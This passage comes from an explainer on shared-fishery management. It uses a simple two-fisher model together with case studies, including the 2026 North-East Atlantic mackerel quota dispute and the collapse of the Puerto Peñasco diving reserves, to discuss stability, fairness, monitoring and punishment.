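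In December 2025 the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the UK made an interim agreement that set a total mackerel catch limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 71% more than the advised 174,357 (Scottish Government, *Management of shared fish stocks*). They claimed shares adding up to 79.45% of that total and expressed regret that there was no lasting deal among all six coastal states. Russia set itself a quota worth 22.5% of the total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Together these claims exceed 100% of the total, before counting the EU's catch.

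Whether each country should control its own quota is a separate question that depends partly on values. A common authority could bring actual catches closer to the joint kernel, but its members would have to give up some control over their fleets. Evidence about past catches can show what countries lose by acting independently, but people may still disagree about whether independence is worth that loss.

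### Whether members' choices count as disturbances

An analyst could treat Ben's decision as a disturbance or as part of how the fishery normally works. If it is a disturbance, the analyst asks whether the fishery can withstand it. If it is normal behaviour, the fishery was never stable at 80 tonnes, because Ben always had a reason to double his catch. The label is a convention, but researchers can observe whether an outside event changes members' behaviour.

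*Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes a cooperative of 22 divers in Puerto Peñasco, Mexico, that closed about 30% of its fishing grounds in 2002 to protect scallops and snails. Over nearly two years and at least 2,000 fishing trips, the researchers confirmed only 13 cases of poaching. The average snail in the closed areas became about 75% heavier.

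News of the abundance spread, and divers from more than 300 kilometres away began fishing at an island reserve. The local divers had no legal right to expel them and had lost the support of local officials. The locals who had fished most at the island decided to take what they could before the outsiders did. Stocks there halved in a month. Within two months every local diver had broken the rules, including in coastal reserves that the outsiders had not touched.

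This is the kind of cascade Goodrich and colleagues describe. It also resembles the equilibrium in which Ana and Ben both take 16 after a shock, because a diver gains nothing by holding back if others are going to empty the reserve anyway. The fishery is only one case, and Cudney-Bueno had helped to organise the divers' meetings and monitoring. But he and Basurto had data from before, during and after the reserves' creation, which makes their account of the sequence credible.

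What counts as the disturbance can still affect who gets the blame. Someone who counts only the outsiders may conclude that the divers needed legal rights to their fishing grounds, while someone who also counts the divers' own rule-breaking may want stronger rules within the cooperative. Researchers could compare similar communities with and without legal rights to see which remedy works better, but how much to blame a diver who joined the rule-breaking late is a moral question.

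### Whose loss counts

Fishing costs more per tonne when fish are scarce. Suppose Ana can therefore stay in business only while the stock is above 65 tonnes. If Ben doubles his catch, the stock falls towards 60 and Ana has to stop fishing. Ben then fishes alone, taking 16 tonnes, and the stock recovers to 80.

Many measures have not changed. The total catch is 16 again, the return time is 1.7 years, the stock can survive a shock of 60 tonnes, and the welfare score for catch and stock is 1. Including equality lowers the score to 0.75 if Ana still belongs to the group, because her catch is zero. If the analyst counts only people who still fish, equality is perfect and the score stays at 1.

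Mullon and Mullon show how such an exclusion can happen. In their model, two fishing systems, such as national fleets, share one stock and one market. Each must earn a certain return on its capital, and can do so only if their combined catch stays below its own limit. If one system can survive a larger combined catch than the other, it can push the catch above its rival's limit and drive that rival out.

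The stronger system may then have no reason to negotiate. If both maximise profit, a deal can benefit both only when the difference between their levels is small. If both maximise fishing capacity, any difference rules out such a deal. Mullon and Mullon therefore recommend reducing differences in financing and technology before introducing more sophisticated economic tools. The result comes from a simplified theoretical model, but it suggests that a group cannot always rely on bargaining to protect its weakest member.

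Accountants could find out whether Ana needs a stock of 65 tonnes, and economists could estimate what she would earn elsewhere, but neither could show that her loss matters more or less than an equal gain for Ben.

### What the model leaves out

Much of the danger in the lake comes from assuming that the fishers take the same tonnage however few fish remain. Suppose each of them takes 10% of the stock a year instead. With a stock of 80 tonnes, they still catch 8 tonnes each, but the stock now recovers from any shock that leaves some fish alive. If only Ben doubles his share, the stock settles at 70 tonnes, and he catches 14 tonnes and Ana 7. If both double their shares, the stock settles at 60 tonnes and they catch 12 tonnes each, more than they started with, so the conflict over doubling disappears.

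Real fisheries fall between these extremes. The four countries that made the mackerel agreement asked scientists to assess a rule under which the fishing rate itself falls as the stock drops below a trigger level. Countries have also cut their catches in response to the stock's decline. Havforskningsinstituttet expected a total catch of about 400,000 tonnes in 2026, roughly half as much as in 2025 but still more than twice what scientists advised. This cut and the arrival of more young fish brought the stock back to just above its limit.

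Another limit of the model is that each fisher has only two options. If they could choose any amount, they could take 12 tonnes each and leave the stock at 60, the same level as when one takes 16 and the other 8. But without a shock, every division of 25 tonnes that gives both fishers something would be a Nash equilibrium, because either fisher would lose by taking less and would destroy the stock by taking more. At a total of 25, the smallest loss of fish would also destroy the stock. More options would therefore allow fairer plans but would not make the group more cautious.

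The model also leaves out conversation. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 256 fishers from four communities in Colombia. In groups of four, they drew fish from a shared stock of 50 over 16 rounds, earned about 14 US cents per fish, and could talk to one another. From the seventh round, some groups faced an actual or possible climate event that would slow the stock's recovery if fewer than 28 fish remained.

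The fishers in these groups took fewer fish than they otherwise would have, especially when they knew that the event had a 50% chance of happening each round, and cooperation did not break down. This result is consistent with the lake example, where the prospect of a large shock makes restraint an equilibrium. But the members of every group in the experiment could talk to each other, so the results do not show how much talking helped. The stakes were also much smaller than a year's income.

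Rumours of poaching spread quickly among the Mexican divers. At their meetings, members who had monitored the reserves could report that the rumours were false, which preserved trust that might otherwise have been lost. Ana and Ben do not have this problem, because the model assumes that each knows what the other catches.

Punishment can change the game directly. A fine worth at least 8 tonnes of fish would remove Ben's reason to double his catch, and taking 8 tonnes each would become an equilibrium with or without the shock. The divers had the formal power to confiscate a member's boat or expel the member, but they mostly relied on shame. When researchers asked the divers how breaking the rules would affect them, all mentioned guilt, the group's opinion of them, or the loss of trust and friendship. Such penalties have little effect on outsiders, who don't depend on the group's friendship.

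Outsiders may respond to other penalties. *Do Social Networks Influence Small-Scale Fishermen's Enforcement of Sea Tenure?* reports that in Pearl Lagoon, Nicaragua, local fishers confronted intruders and reported them to an inspector, who seized some of their equipment. The share of fishers in each community who had seen outsiders during the past year fell from at least 80% in 2011 to 67–75% in 2012. The study suggests that enforcement may have deterred the intruders, but a change over a single year could have other causes.

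Cooperation also depends on fishers believing that they are being monitored. *Risk tolerance and control perception in a game-theoretic bioeconomic model* uses data from a shrimp fishery at Laguna. In its simulations, cooperation almost vanished when fishers perceived little control, and in the worst case 80% of them caught as much as they could. These results show what the model's assumptions imply rather than what the fishers of Laguna did.

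Countries can also punish one another, although no government stands above them. In August 2026 the members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times reports that ships from other member countries may not refuel vessels that carry more than this or take fish from them at sea. The rule makes overfishing harder even if Russia does not consent, but it does not cap Russia's catch in national waters.
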